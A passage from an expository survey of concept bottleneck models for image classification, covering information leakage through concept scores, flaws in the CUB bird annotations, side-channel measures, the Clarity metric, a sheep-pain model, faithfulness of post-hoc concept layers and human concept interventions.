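Even with distillation, the non-linear model is 5.7 points behind the probe. On Places365, a scene dataset, it reaches 35.4% against the probe's 47.3%. Much of the apparent success of linear concept models on this test therefore depended on a design in which the concepts hardly mattered.

Distillation cannot add information to the concept scores, which are fixed before it begins, but it trains the label predictor to imitate a classifier that uses no concepts. Tapli and colleagues say that distilled models still need to be checked for whether they use information outside the written list of concepts.

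They also propose a way to screen a list of concepts before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores, convert the scores to shares with a softmax, and compute the entropy of the shares. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out. With SAIL's scores on the ImageNet categories, GPT-3's phrases had an entropy of 3.66 and the Roman law terms 4.50, close to the maximum of 4.61. With CLIP's scores, the two lists had nearly the same entropy. With CLIP's scores on the birds, the Roman law terms came out as slightly more suitable than the birds' own attributes (4.42 against 4.46), so the test depends heavily on which vision-language model supplies the scores.

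### Allowing only a few concepts per label

Srivastava and colleagues limit how many concepts each label can use. Their *number of effective concepts* is the average number of nonzero weights per label. They recommend comparing models at five, which is few enough for a person to read and makes it harder for random concepts to approximate a probe.

VLG-CBM also tries to tie its concepts to visible evidence. A language model proposes phrases for each class, and an object detector looks for each phrase in that class's training images. Phrases that the detector never finds are dropped, which removes ones like "loud music" that describe nothing visible. The rest become yes-or-no training labels for the concept layer, with a "yes" wherever the detector drew a sufficiently confident box. But the class label still influences the concept labels, because the detector searches an image only for the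 phrases proposed for its class. If the language model didn't list a visible attribute for that class, the attribute counts as absent.

The table gives accuracy, in percent, with five effective concepts per label. "Random" is a concept layer with random weights.

| Test and encoder | Random | LaBo | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP RN50 | 18.0 | 24.3 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| Birds, CLIP RN50 | 25.4 | 42.0 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
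| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 41.5 | – | 60.3 | 73.2 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 trained on birds | 68.9 | – | 53.5 | 75.8 |

With the CLIP encoder, the limit works fairly well. Random concepts do poorly, and VLG-CBM scores far higher. LaBo's result understates the original model's accuracy, because Srivastava and colleagues replaced its label predictor with a sparse one, which LaBo was not designed to use.

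With an encoder trained on the birds, five random concepts per species give 68.9% accuracy, which is higher than the label-free method reaches with real concepts. The encoder's features already separate the species, and the label predictor can choose the five most useful of 512 random mixtures of those features for each species. VLG-CBM beats this baseline by 6.9 points, and only that margin is clear evidence for the value of its concepts. Anyone reporting the accuracy of a concept model could run the same baseline on the encoder their model uses.

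Showing a person only a model's top five concepts differs from training the model with five. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each species in bird classifiers. This changed 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions, 49% of the label-free model's and 81% of LaBo's. A short list of LaBo's most important phrases may therefore look like a sensible explanation even though most of the decision depends on phrases missing from the list.

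### Descriptions with and without the class name

CLIP can also use written attributes without further training. In Menon and Vondrick's 2022 method, a language model lists attributes of each class, and CLIP scores the image against sentences that combine the class name with one attribute, such as "a strawberry which has seeds". CLIP then predicts the class with the highest average score. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured 59.5% accuracy on ImageNet with this method, compared with 55.3% using class names alone.

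The extra 4.2 points may not come from the attributes. Gare and colleagues recount that Roth and colleagues got about the same accuracy when they kept the class names but replaced the descriptions with random words. Averaging over many differently worded sentences seems to help CLIP whether or not the added text is true.

Gare and colleagues ran the opposite test, removing the class names and keeping the attributes. Accuracy fell from 59.5% to 15.5%, so most of it evidently came from the names. Still, 15.5% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, and some of the loss is unavoidable because a few general attributes can't single out one class in a thousand.

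They blame the way the attributes are chosen. A language model given only the word "strawberry" will list "red", but one ImageNet variant consists of black-and-white sketches, where "red" counts against every strawberry. They instead rank a pool of attributes by how well each matches training images of the class, and keep the top five. This raised accuracy without class names to 19.4% with the language model's own pool of attributes, and to 23.8% with a larger pool.

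They conclude from this that the way attributes are selected matters rather than the vocabulary they come from, but their numbers don't support that. Better selection added 3.9 points and the larger vocabulary another 4.4. When they lifted the limit of five and used 16 images per class, the larger pool reached 45.5% and the language model's pool only 18.1% under the same selection procedure.

LaBo's phrases contain no class names, so its accuracy can't come directly from class names. But LaBo learns its weights from labeled images, which gives it other ways to recognize a class.

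### How a score can say more than its concept

Concept scores, like captions, can leak information about the label that isn't part of what the words say. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a definition in terms of mutual information. A concept score leaks information about the label if

*I*(score; label) > *I*(true concept; label)

If half of the 200 bird species have black wings, the true answer to "black wings?" supplies at most 1 bit about the species. But a model could score every black-winged bird above 0.9 and still give each species a different score, such as 0.9124 for crows and 0.9131 for ravens. Every score would count as a correct "yes", and the label predictor could identify the species from the exact score.

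A concept's score can also carry information about another concept, beyond what the true concepts reveal about each other. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate measures for this leakage between concepts and for leakage about the label.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the hidden decimals but doesn't always stop the leak. If the training labels are identical for every photograph of a species, a model can learn to recognize the species by any means and output that species' standard list of answers, in which case the rounded answers still encode the species.

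### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues examined this possibility in detail in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026). CUB, the collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, has become the standard test for concept models. Most researchers train on Koh and colleagues' majority-vote concept labels, which are identical for every photograph of a species.

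Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels match the original annotations of each photograph for only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs, or 84% when counting only the answers annotators were most certain about. Sometimes the species label gives a leg color when the legs are hidden. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw an attribute that the species label marks as absent, for instance because only one sex has it.

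Concept models trained on the species labels match them about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model that labeled only what is visible would match them about 82% of the time, so anything well above that must come from recognizing the species. This is a little too strong, because a single crowd worker annotated each photograph. A more careful observer might have agreed with the species labels more often, though no observer could report the color of legs that are out of view.

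They then tested how well the concepts alone identify a bird. Classifiers that received the annotators' 112 answers about each photograph, but not the image, identified the species correctly at most 37.5% of the time. Species-level concept labels would have made this test meaningless, since each species has its own pattern of answers and a lookup table would score 100%. The 37.5% is a reference point that a model using concept scores computed from the image could exceed, because some annotations are wrong and a score can express how curved a beak is, where an annotator could only say yes or no.

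Saralajew and colleagues looked for the source of the remaining accuracy by restricting what each concept score could depend on. Each feature of an ordinary network can depend on the whole photograph, so a score for "black wings" may reflect the head or the background. The researchers replaced the ordinary network with BagNet, whose features each depend on one small square of the image. They trained every model in the table to predict only the concepts, then froze the concept scores and trained a linear probe to predict the species from them. All figures are in percent.

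| What each feature can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| A square of 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| A square of 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| A square of 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Going from the whole image to 33-pixel squares reduces concept accuracy by 5 points and species accuracy by 29, to roughly the level the annotators' answers support. So most of the species information in the ordinary model's scores came from outside any small patch. Some of that information was legitimate, because a small square can't show a bird's shape or the full pattern of a wing. BagNet also differs from ResNet-50 in other ways, so the 29 points don't measure leakage precisely.

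Training on the species and the concepts together recovered some of the lost accuracy. With 33-pixel squares, it raised the accuracy of predicting a bird's species from its concept scores from 43% to 55%, but lowered the accuracy of the concept scores themselves from 90% to 71%.

A further experiment suggests that concept scores also carry information unrelated to any single attribute. A standard concept score is a dot product, so it equals the length of the feature vector times the length of the concept's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Only the cosine measures how well the two directions match. In a standard model, the lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores, and long feature vectors activated many concepts at once. Fixing all the lengths at 1 reduced concept accuracy only slightly, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to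 3.4%.

### Covering up the evidence

Even when a concept's score depends on only a small square of the photograph, that square may show the wrong part of the bird. CUB records where the beak, wings, tail and other parts are in each photograph, so Saralajew and colleagues could check whether each score's strongest response was near the right part. In the model with 33-pixel squares trained on species labels, the strongest response was near the right part for 80% of head concepts, 21% of wing concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The wing and tail scores mostly depended on the head, which is the best clue to the species. Training on the per-photograph annotations reduced this bias. The figure rose to 39% for wings but only 8% for tails, and fell to 59% for heads.

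They also blurred the part that a concept describes and recorded how far its score fell. A grounded score should fall more when the blur covers its evidence than when it covers something else. In the model with small squares, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the described part lowered the score by 0.44 on average, which was 0.36 more than blurring a random area. The same bias toward heads appeared here, as blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.76, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.14.

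The second model in this test was a *concept embedding model*, which represents each concept by vectors as well as a score and passes the vectors to the label predictor. Blurring the relevant part lowered the concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, by 0.034, barely more than blurring a random area did. But it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

### Side channels

The vectors in a concept embedding model can carry information that its concept scores do not. Saralajew and colleagues estimated how much information passes through this side channel by training a linear probe on the scores alone. The full model classified 76.9% of the birds correctly, and the probe 69.7%. With per-photograph annotations, which made the concepts harder to predict, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%, so the model depended more on its side channel.

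Other side channels are simpler. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* includes a version that adds a second term to the bottleneck's prediction:

total for a label = *f*(concept scores) + *r*(image features)

Here *f* is a readable label predictor, such as a weighted sum, and *r* can supply whatever the concepts leave out. A person can see how much each part contributed, but not why *r* has the value it does.

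Debot and Marra measure the cost by switching the side channel off. They replace its content with values that don't depend on the image and run the model again. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same:

SIS = (number of images with the same label in both runs) ÷ (number of images)

At 100%, the side channel never changes the label, and at 60% it decides four labels in ten. With 1,000 test images, the measured score is within about 4.3 points of the true one with 95% confidence. (Their own example gives 2 points, but the inequality they cite implies the wider margin.)

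Models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy had low scores even when the task was to add two handwritten digits. The concepts in that task are the digits themselves, so the side channel was unnecessary. Training only for accuracy can therefore produce a model that uses a side channel even when the concepts are enough.

They therefore add a penalty for disagreement between the two runs. A linear model trained without the penalty to predict whether celebrities in photographs looked young reached 84.9% accuracy, but many of its largest weights were on unnamed side-channel units. With the penalty, accuracy was 84.8% and the largest weights were on concepts such as gray hair. When the task was adding digits, the linear models could be either accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both, because a weighted sum of yes-or-no concepts can't do the addition.

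The score can't detect leakage inside the concept scores. A model without a side channel gets 100% by definition, even if its concepts are random strings.

### Counting correct concepts

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, check the concepts themselves against annotations of each photograph. Their models select a set of active concepts for each image and predict the label from those alone. *Precision* is the share of active concepts that annotators also marked as present, and *sparsity* is the share of all concepts that are inactive. Clarity is the harmonic mean of these two and the model's accuracy:

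Clarity = 3 ÷ (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

An ordinary average would let high accuracy make up for wrong concepts. The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest of the three values. Here are two of their bird classifiers, both built on CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder:

| Source of concept scores | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's match with the attribute's name | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
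| A predictor trained on annotated attributes | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The more accurate classifier is wrong on 85% of the concepts it uses, which is not much better than chance. In the two photographs that Panousis and Marcos show, annotators had marked 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so picking attributes at random would be right about 9% of the time. CLIP was also poor at ranking the attributes, with an AUC of 0.57 on this encoder, where guessing gives 0.5. Stilted attribute names such as "underparts color orange" may partly explain these results, but the bird concepts that models take straight from CLIP are still worth checking.

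The usual measure of concept accuracy can hide such failures because it counts every correct "no". About nine in ten attributes are absent from a typical photograph, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 90%.

Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images and asked whether they thought the model had classified each image correctly. Average trust in a model had a correlation of 0.97 with its Clarity and 0.94 with its precision alone. These correlations are across a handful of models rather than individual answers, so the small difference between them is weak evidence that Clarity predicts trust better. Accuracy was negatively correlated with trust, which is worrying because the field mostly ranks models by accuracy.

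Clarity needs annotations of each photograph. Few datasets have them, and CUB's contain errors. Clarity also doesn't test where a score comes from, so a model that inferred a bird's wing color from its head would get full credit whenever the inference was right.

### Is some leakage legitimate?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and if relying on the listed concepts alone makes a model inaccurate, people won't use it. So the label predictor needs some access to information the list leaves out.

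On this view, leakage is *benign* if it meets two conditions. First, the leaked part of the representation supplies the information about the label that the true concepts lack. Writing *R* for that part, *C* for the true concepts, *X* for the image and *Y* for the label, this means

*I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*)

Second, the information the model uses about each concept stays in the part that a person changes when editing that concept. Espinosa Zarlenga encourages both with an extra training term, which penalizes the model for predicting the wrong label when its concept values are replaced with the correct ones. This pushes the label predictor to use the concepts for the information they can provide and the other units for the rest.

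The main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck named the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A model with the same concepts, 500 additional units without names, and the extra training term reached 73.3%. It predicted the concepts about as well as the strict bottleneck did (an AUC of 0.937 against 0.939). For each species, the five concepts with the largest weights in each model had an average of 4.3 in common, about as many as between two training runs of the strict bottleneck. Without the extra term, the average was only 2.0.

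Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as evidence that the leaky model uses its concepts in much the same way and is no less interpretable by the usual measures. The overlap is impressive, but it leaves out the combined effect of the other 500 units. Many small weights can outweigh five large ones, as Srivastava and colleagues found when they pruned LaBo. The leaky model's additional 25.7 points of accuracy must also come from information outside the 22 concepts, so the concept list can't explain many of its correct labels.

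Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict bottleneck makes more mistakes without explaining any more. This argument is persuasive if the user mainly wants correct labels, but weaker if they want to check them, because a strict bottleneck's mistakes can reveal that a concept is missing, while a side channel fills the gap without showing what was missing. Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't dispute that leakage can help a model exploit misleading patterns in its training data, but considers this a problem with neural networks in general.

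Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, and ask only that researchers find out where the additional accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. For a model with a separate side channel, Debot and Marra's test could partly answer this question for each photograph. Running the model once with the side channel and once without it would show a birdwatcher whether the listed attributes were enough to produce the label.

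## Does a visible concept layer make a model easier to evaluate?

A concept layer gives testers more to check than a label alone, because each score has a name that a person can compare with the image. These checks catch faults that don't show up in overall accuracy, but they require the right answer for each concept, which few datasets include. Testers can also examine an ordinary network in words after training, which doesn't reduce its accuracy but leaves more of its computation unexplained.

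*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that looks for streaks in a photograph of a skin lesion before it predicts melanoma. A doctor could check whether the lesion has streaks, and whether streaks raise the predicted probability of melanoma, as they should. It also matters whether the streak score responds to the streaks themselves. Saralajew and colleagues ran a similar test on birds by locating and blurring body parts.

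### Tracing one mistake

These checks can locate the cause of a wrong label. With the invented weights for the two red birds, the cardinal's lead was 5 × (red beak) + (black face) − 5 × (black wings). Suppose the model gives a photograph scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and answers "cardinal", but the bird is a flycatcher with a dark beak, a black face and black wings. A tester can replace the scores with the right answers and recompute the lead:

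| Scores used | Cardinal's lead | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 4.3 | cardinal |
| Black wings corrected to 1 | 0.3 | cardinal |
| Red beak corrected to 0 | −0.2 | flycatcher |
| All three correct | −4.0 | flycatcher |

Correcting the beak score alone fixes the label, while correcting the wing score alone does not, so the beak score contributed most to the error. The weights give the right label for this bird once the scores are correct.

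A tester can check a model's concepts for one photograph by looking at it. But measuring how often each fault occurs requires a dataset with correct concept labels, and such datasets are expensive. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used the bird photographs, whose annotations are noisy and incomplete. No other dataset appeared in more than 22 papers.

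Researchers have built artificial datasets in which they know every concept and the exact rule for the label. One contains drawings of two made-up types of robot, and a chosen rule determines each robot's type from features such as the shape of its feet. They can give the label predictor the true concepts instead of the predicted ones, so any remaining mistakes must come from the rule it learned.

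Their other dataset shows why concept accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the label rule. The model classifies completed Sudoku grids as valid or invalid using 27 concepts, one for whether each row, column or block contains all nine digits. A single wrong concept makes it reject a valid grid. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time, independently, the model rejects 1 − 0.99²⁷ ≈ 24% of valid grids. If the label depended instead on a weighted sum of overlapping clues, the same error rate might have little effect.

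### Pain in sheep

In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) carried out several of these checks on models that judge pain from photographs of sheep. Trained observers can rate this pain with a scale that lists signs in the ears, eyes and nose. The dataset has 334 photographs of sheep in no pain, 126 in moderate pain and 24 in severe pain. Each photograph's label is the most severe level that any part of the face shows.

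The first model compared each part of the face with written descriptions from the scale and added the result to the image features, so it was not a bottleneck. Individual descriptions barely affected its predictions, even though its output looked convincing, with fluent sentences that named clinical signs and a tidy map of how much attention each description received. Removing a description changed the total for the predicted label by only about 0.0001, when the totals themselves were between about 1 and 10. The description with the largest effect pointed the same way as the predicted pain level in only 28 of 86 regions. The model was spreading its attention almost evenly over the descriptions, so it added nearly the same vector to every image.

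They then built a bottleneck that scores eight states, such as "ear rotated" and "eye partly closed", and predicts the pain level from a weighted sum of those scores. The model learned from both the pain levels and human annotations of the state of each part of the face.

A program that always answered "no pain" would be right 69% of the time on this dataset. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán therefore rely mainly on *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance:

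*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of images on which the model's answer matches the correct label, and *p*ₑ is the share on which it would match by chance, given how often each label occurs. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a model that always answers "no pain".

The bottleneck had a kappa of 0.524 (80.4% accuracy). The first model reached 0.578 (81.4%), and a plain network without descriptions reached 0.609 (83.1%). The bottleneck's kappa was therefore 0.05 to 0.09 lower than the other models', and its accuracy was 1.0 to 2.7 percentage points lower. These differences are uncertain because the bottleneck's kappa had a standard deviation of 0.077 across the five splits of the data.

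### Why pooled concept accuracy misleads

The bottleneck predicted the right state for 80.1% of the 1,941 annotated regions. This *pooled* accuracy, which counts all the regions together, is lower than the 86.9% that a program would get by always predicting the most common state for each part of the face. That program would never detect a sign of pain.

*Recall* for a concept is the share of its true cases that the model detects. It is a better measure here because good results on the common states can't hide poor results on the rare ones, which indicate pain. The table also gives each state's weight toward "no pain" in the label predictor. These weights are comparable only between states of the same part of the face.

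| State | Severity on the scale | Cases | Share within its part of the face | Recall | Weight toward "no pain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear flat | 0 | 762 | 87.0% | 97.5% | +0.107 |
| Ear rotated | 1 | 80 | 9.1% | 52.5% | +0.002 |
| Ear flipped | 2 | 34 | 3.9% | 32.4% | −0.109 |
| Eye open | 0 | 629 | 85.8% | 97.5% | +0.248 |
| Eye partly closed | 1 | 104 | 14.2% | 58.7% | −0.248 |
| Nose, shallow U | 0 | 296 | 89.2% | 24.3% | −0.257 |
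| Nose, shallow V | 1 | 35 | 10.5% | 37.1% | −0.362 |
| Nose, extended V | 2 | 1 | 0.3% | 0% | +0.619 |

The model detected more than half of the rotated ears and partly closed eyes and still recognized nearly all the normal ones. Its recall averaged 0.563 over the seven states that occur more than once, compared with 0.429 for the simple program.

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán attribute the model's low pooled accuracy to a trade-off for detecting rare signs, but their results suggest that a poor nose detector accounts for the whole shortfall. On noses, the model was right 26% of the time, while the simple program would be right 89% of the time. On ears and eyes together, the model was right about 91% of the time, compared with 86% for the program.

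Recall for a single state can also mislead, since a model that called every nose a shallow V would have perfect recall for that state. The model's 37.1% recall for shallow-V noses is about four percentage points above the 33% expected from choosing among the three nose states at random. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán count the result in the model's favor because it is 3.5 times the state's share.

The weights let a reader check the label rule. For ears and eyes, the weight toward "no pain" falls as the sign becomes more severe, although the concept annotations did not include severity. For noses, the extended V is the most severe sign but has the largest weight toward "no pain". It occurs only once in the dataset, yet the model predicted it six times in the first twelve test images, always on a nose that annotators had marked as normal. The score evidently tracks some other feature that is common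 in healthy sheep, so the weight is sensible but the name "extended V" is wrong.

Individual photographs show the same faults. The model labeled one sheep in moderate pain as pain-free, although it had correctly scored one eye as partly closed. One such sign is enough for moderate pain under the label definitions, but the normal readings elsewhere outweighed it, so the fault was in the label rule. The model also labeled a sheep in severe pain as pain-free, but it had read every part of the face as normal, which is a concept error. It labeled a healthy sheep correctly despite scoring its nose as an extended V, and the case still counts as a success in label accuracy.

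Training on the annotated regions made the scores meaningful. Without it, concept accuracy fell from 80.1% to 10.9%, although kappa hardly changed (0.528).

The model also mixes information between parts of the face before scoring them, so the score for an eye depends partly on the ears and nose. Without this mixing, concept accuracy rose to 91.1%, but kappa fell to 0.446. Using the whole face helps in judging pain, but it makes the eye score less informative about the eye itself. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán caution that they had too few sheep in severe pain to draw conclusions about such cases, and that they haven't tested whether the explanations help farmers.

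### Do people see the concepts that CLIP finds?

LaBo's phrases come from GPT-3, so its datasets have no annotations for them. Yang and colleagues had crowd workers judge the phrases instead. From each of LaBo's 11 datasets, they took 20 classes and the five highest-weighted phrases for each class. Three workers per phrase looked at about ten images and picked those that the phrase described. Each set included two unrelated images to catch careless answers.

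On average, workers picked 24.0% of the images from a phrase's own class (*factuality*) and 14.1% of the images that CLIP scored highest for the phrase (*groundability*). So people usually didn't see a concept even in the images that CLIP scored highest for it.

A low factuality score doesn't always mean that a phrase is false of the class, because a feature such as a bird's red bill may be hidden in the image. Low groundability is harder to explain this way, since CLIP could choose from all the images. Yang and colleagues point out that CLIP has trouble with phrases that combine several attributes, and that the low resolution of the CIFAR images made the workers' task harder. But resolution can't explain much, because the two CIFAR datasets had the highest and lowest groundability of the ten datasets other than ImageNet (19.8% for CIFAR-100 and 5.7% for CIFAR-10).

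The ratings are also noisy. Pairs of workers agreed about 70% of the time, and for 10.2% of the phrases, most workers reported not knowing some of the words. Experts might accept more of the phrases, and medical students did the rating for KnoBo, a later medical model from the same group. Still, 24% is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the phrases as largely factual.

Part of the problem is a trade-off between specific and recognizable concepts. "Dark brown or black" is easy to recognize, but it is among LaBo's top phrases for both melanoma and ordinary moles. "Black horn on each side of their head" identifies the horned lark, but to recognize it CLIP has to find the right parts in the right arrangement. LaBo's selection formula tends to favor specific phrases. When Yang and colleagues picked phrases at random from GPT-3's candidates instead, groundability rose from 14.1%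 to 22.5%, and factuality hardly changed (22.8%). Compared with random selection, the formula reduced groundability by more than a third, and it improved accuracy by only 0.65 points when LaBo was trained on all the data.

### Right labels from wrong concepts

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, study concept bottlenecks that researchers add to a network after training it. They call the concept layer *faithful* if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on images from the actual task.

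The main test uses drawings of single objects, such as a red striped square, whose shape, color and texture determine one of 36 classes. Two label predictors receive the same concept scores. One is trained on the scores and labels in the usual way, and the other is the correct rule for mapping true concepts to classes, not adjusted to fit the scores. All figures are percent accuracy on the task.

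| How the concept layer learned its concepts | Concepts | Labels, learned predictor | Labels, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings from the task, correct concept labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Very different images, correct concept labels | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Drawings from the task, 25% random errors in the concept labels | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Drawings from the task, concept labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
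| Drawings from the task, concept labels from the object detector Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The learned predictor is nearly perfect in every row. It only needs scores that differ between classes, so it can adapt to a "striped" score that tracks something other than stripes. The correct rule can't adapt, and its accuracy falls sharply when the scores don't match their names. Pooled concept accuracy is misleading here too, since only 4% of labels were correct when 85% of concepts were, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present, which lowers pooled accuracy only slightly.

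Random labeling errors did little harm because they mostly cancel out during training. Errors do harm when they follow something in the image, as when a labeler reports a boat wherever there is water. For a concept with true label *c* and assigned label *c̃*, Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a layer trained on the assigned labels stays faithful if, for every image feature *h*ⱼ,

average of (*c̃* − *c*) × *h*ⱼ ≈ 0

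If the labeler mistakes water for boats, this average is positive for a feature that detects water, and training makes the "boat" score respond to water.

Checking this condition requires true concept labels. When the concepts come from a different set of images, a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart can warn of errors without those labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained such a classifier and found that the more easily it separated the two sets, the more errors the concept layer made on the new set, with a correlation above 0.9.

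The drop to 4% is probably an extreme case, because Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs and the test used geometric shapes on a white background. Comparing a learned predictor with a fixed rule is useful beyond this example, but only for tasks where someone can write down the correct rule.

### Examining an ordinary network in words

If people have to test concept names anyway, they could keep the most accurate network and look for nameable features inside it. This is probably the strongest objection to building a bottleneck for evaluation, and several tools support it.

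Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use sparse autoencoders to split the feature vectors of vision models into 24,576 components. A person names a component by looking at the image patches that activate it most. To test the name, the researchers reduce the component, convert the result back into a feature vector and run the rest of the network on it. Reducing a "blue feathers" component in a photograph of a blue jay changed the label to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird that isn't blue. In a model that labels each part of a scene, reducing a "sand" component relabeled the sand as "earth, ground" and "water" and left the labels of other areas nearly unchanged.

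These experiments show that the components affect the output, which a linear probe can't show, but they don't establish what the components detect. If the "blue feathers" component detected blue jays as a whole, reducing it could also have made a similar bird the next best match. Stevens and colleagues mostly present individual examples rather than success rates, and acknowledge that finding useful components still takes manual exploration.

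*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presents MILAN, a program that automates the naming. For each unit of a network, it collects the 15 images that activate the unit most, *E*, and searches for the description *d* with the highest value of

log *p*(*d* | *E*) − *λ* log *p*(*d*)

The first term measures how likely a person is to describe those images with *d*. The second penalizes descriptions that people would use for almost any unit, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty.

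In one experiment, researchers trained a network on photographs, half of which had the object's name written in a corner. Its accuracy was 69.9% on test photographs without misleading text, but 58.8% on those with random names in the corner. The researchers used MILAN's descriptions to find 300 units that respond to writing, and deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 points. A list of concepts written in advance would probably not have included "text in the corner", so open-ended tools have an advantage in finding faults that nobody expected. But the descriptions can be wrong. MILAN described a unit that responded to brass instruments, among other things, as detecting "noodle dishes".

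In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues train a linear map from an ordinary network's features to CLIP's embeddings, so that people can score any phrase they choose against those features. For 28 annotated attributes, the scores had an AUC of 0.8. ObjectNet's photographs, which were taken in people's homes, scored much higher for "indoors" than ImageNet's, which helped to explain why ImageNet models do poorly on them. As with a linear probe, though, the network may not use this information to choose a label.

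De Santis and colleagues call a component's name a hypothesis about what it does, and one that is often hard to validate. A concept score's name is also a hypothesis, as the sheep's noses show. But in a strict bottleneck, the label depends only on the listed scores, so testers know when they have checked everything. In an ordinary network, thoroughly testing ten components reveals little about what the thousands of others contribute. Sparse autoencoders also reproduce the feature vector imperfectly. Stevens and colleagues add the remainder back before computing the output, so part of the computation uses unnamed numbers.

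The bottleneck's advantage shrinks as its list of concepts grows, since hardly anyone would test LaBo's 10,000 bird phrases one by one. The advantage also disappears if the concept scores carry information that the concept names don't describe.

De Santis and colleagues combine the two approaches. GPT-4.1 names each of a network's components by looking at ten images that activate it and ten that don't. It then marks each named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images. A new concept layer learns from these marks instead of using the components' own values. Testers can compare the layer's scores with GPT-4.1's marks on images that the layer hasn't seen. But any systematic mistakes GPT-4.1 makes will affect both the scores and the marks used to test them.

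## Can people control a model by editing its concepts?

Correct edits to a model's concepts usually make its labels more accurate, sometimes by a large margin. But in most experiments the edits come from the dataset's annotations rather than from a user. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, let ordinary people edit the concepts. The participants changed only a fifth to a third of the wrong concepts, and they were 2 to 4 points more accurate than people who saw only the model's label. That difference could be due to chance.

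### What a person can edit

A person can correct a concept for one image, change the rule that turns concepts into labels, or choose which concepts the model may use. With the invented weights for the two red birds, the cardinal's lead over the flycatcher is

5 × (red beak) + (black face) − 5 × (black wings)

Suppose a cardinal's beak is in shadow, and the model gives scores of 0.1 for the red beak, 0.8 for the black face and 0.3 for black wings. The lead for "cardinal" is 0.5 + 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.2, so the label is "flycatcher". A birdwatcher who can make out the beak sets its score to 1. The lead becomes 5 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 4.3, and the probability of "cardinal" rises from 45% to 99%. The model hasn't changed, so the next shaded beak will need the same correction.

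Changing the rule affects every photograph. If the birdwatcher instead reduces the weight on black wings from 5 to 4, the lead for this photograph becomes 0.1 and the label is right. But a flycatcher with scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, which the old rule labeled correctly (a lead of −0.7), is now mislabeled a cardinal (a lead of 0.2).

Removing a concept can do more damage. Without black wings, the lead is 5 × (red beak) + (black face), which is never negative, so the model would never prefer "flycatcher". Someone would have to refit the remaining weights.

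Editing the rule also relies on the concept names being accurate. In Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán's sheep model, the score named for the most severe nose shape was mostly high for healthy sheep, and its weight linked it to "no pain". A vet who trusted the name would want to reverse that weight, but doing so would push the model towards predicting pain in healthy sheep.

Some designs let people choose the concepts. Cagliyan and colleagues describe OpenCBM, which lets users add, remove or replace written concepts after training. Yatskar's group chose the concepts before training for KnoBo, a medical model restricted to clinically relevant ones. But removing a concept doesn't guarantee that the model stops using it, because the remaining concept scores can contain the same information.

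### Corrections from an oracle

Koh and colleagues call a correction for one image an *intervention*. They simulated the expert with an *oracle*, a program that looks up the true value of a concept in the dataset's annotations. On the knee x-rays, the oracle replaced the model's concept values with the true ones one at a time, in an order fixed beforehand on held-out images. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

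Most of these corrections came from a single radiologist's readings. Koh and colleagues say this suggests that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but that only careful studies with people could show it.

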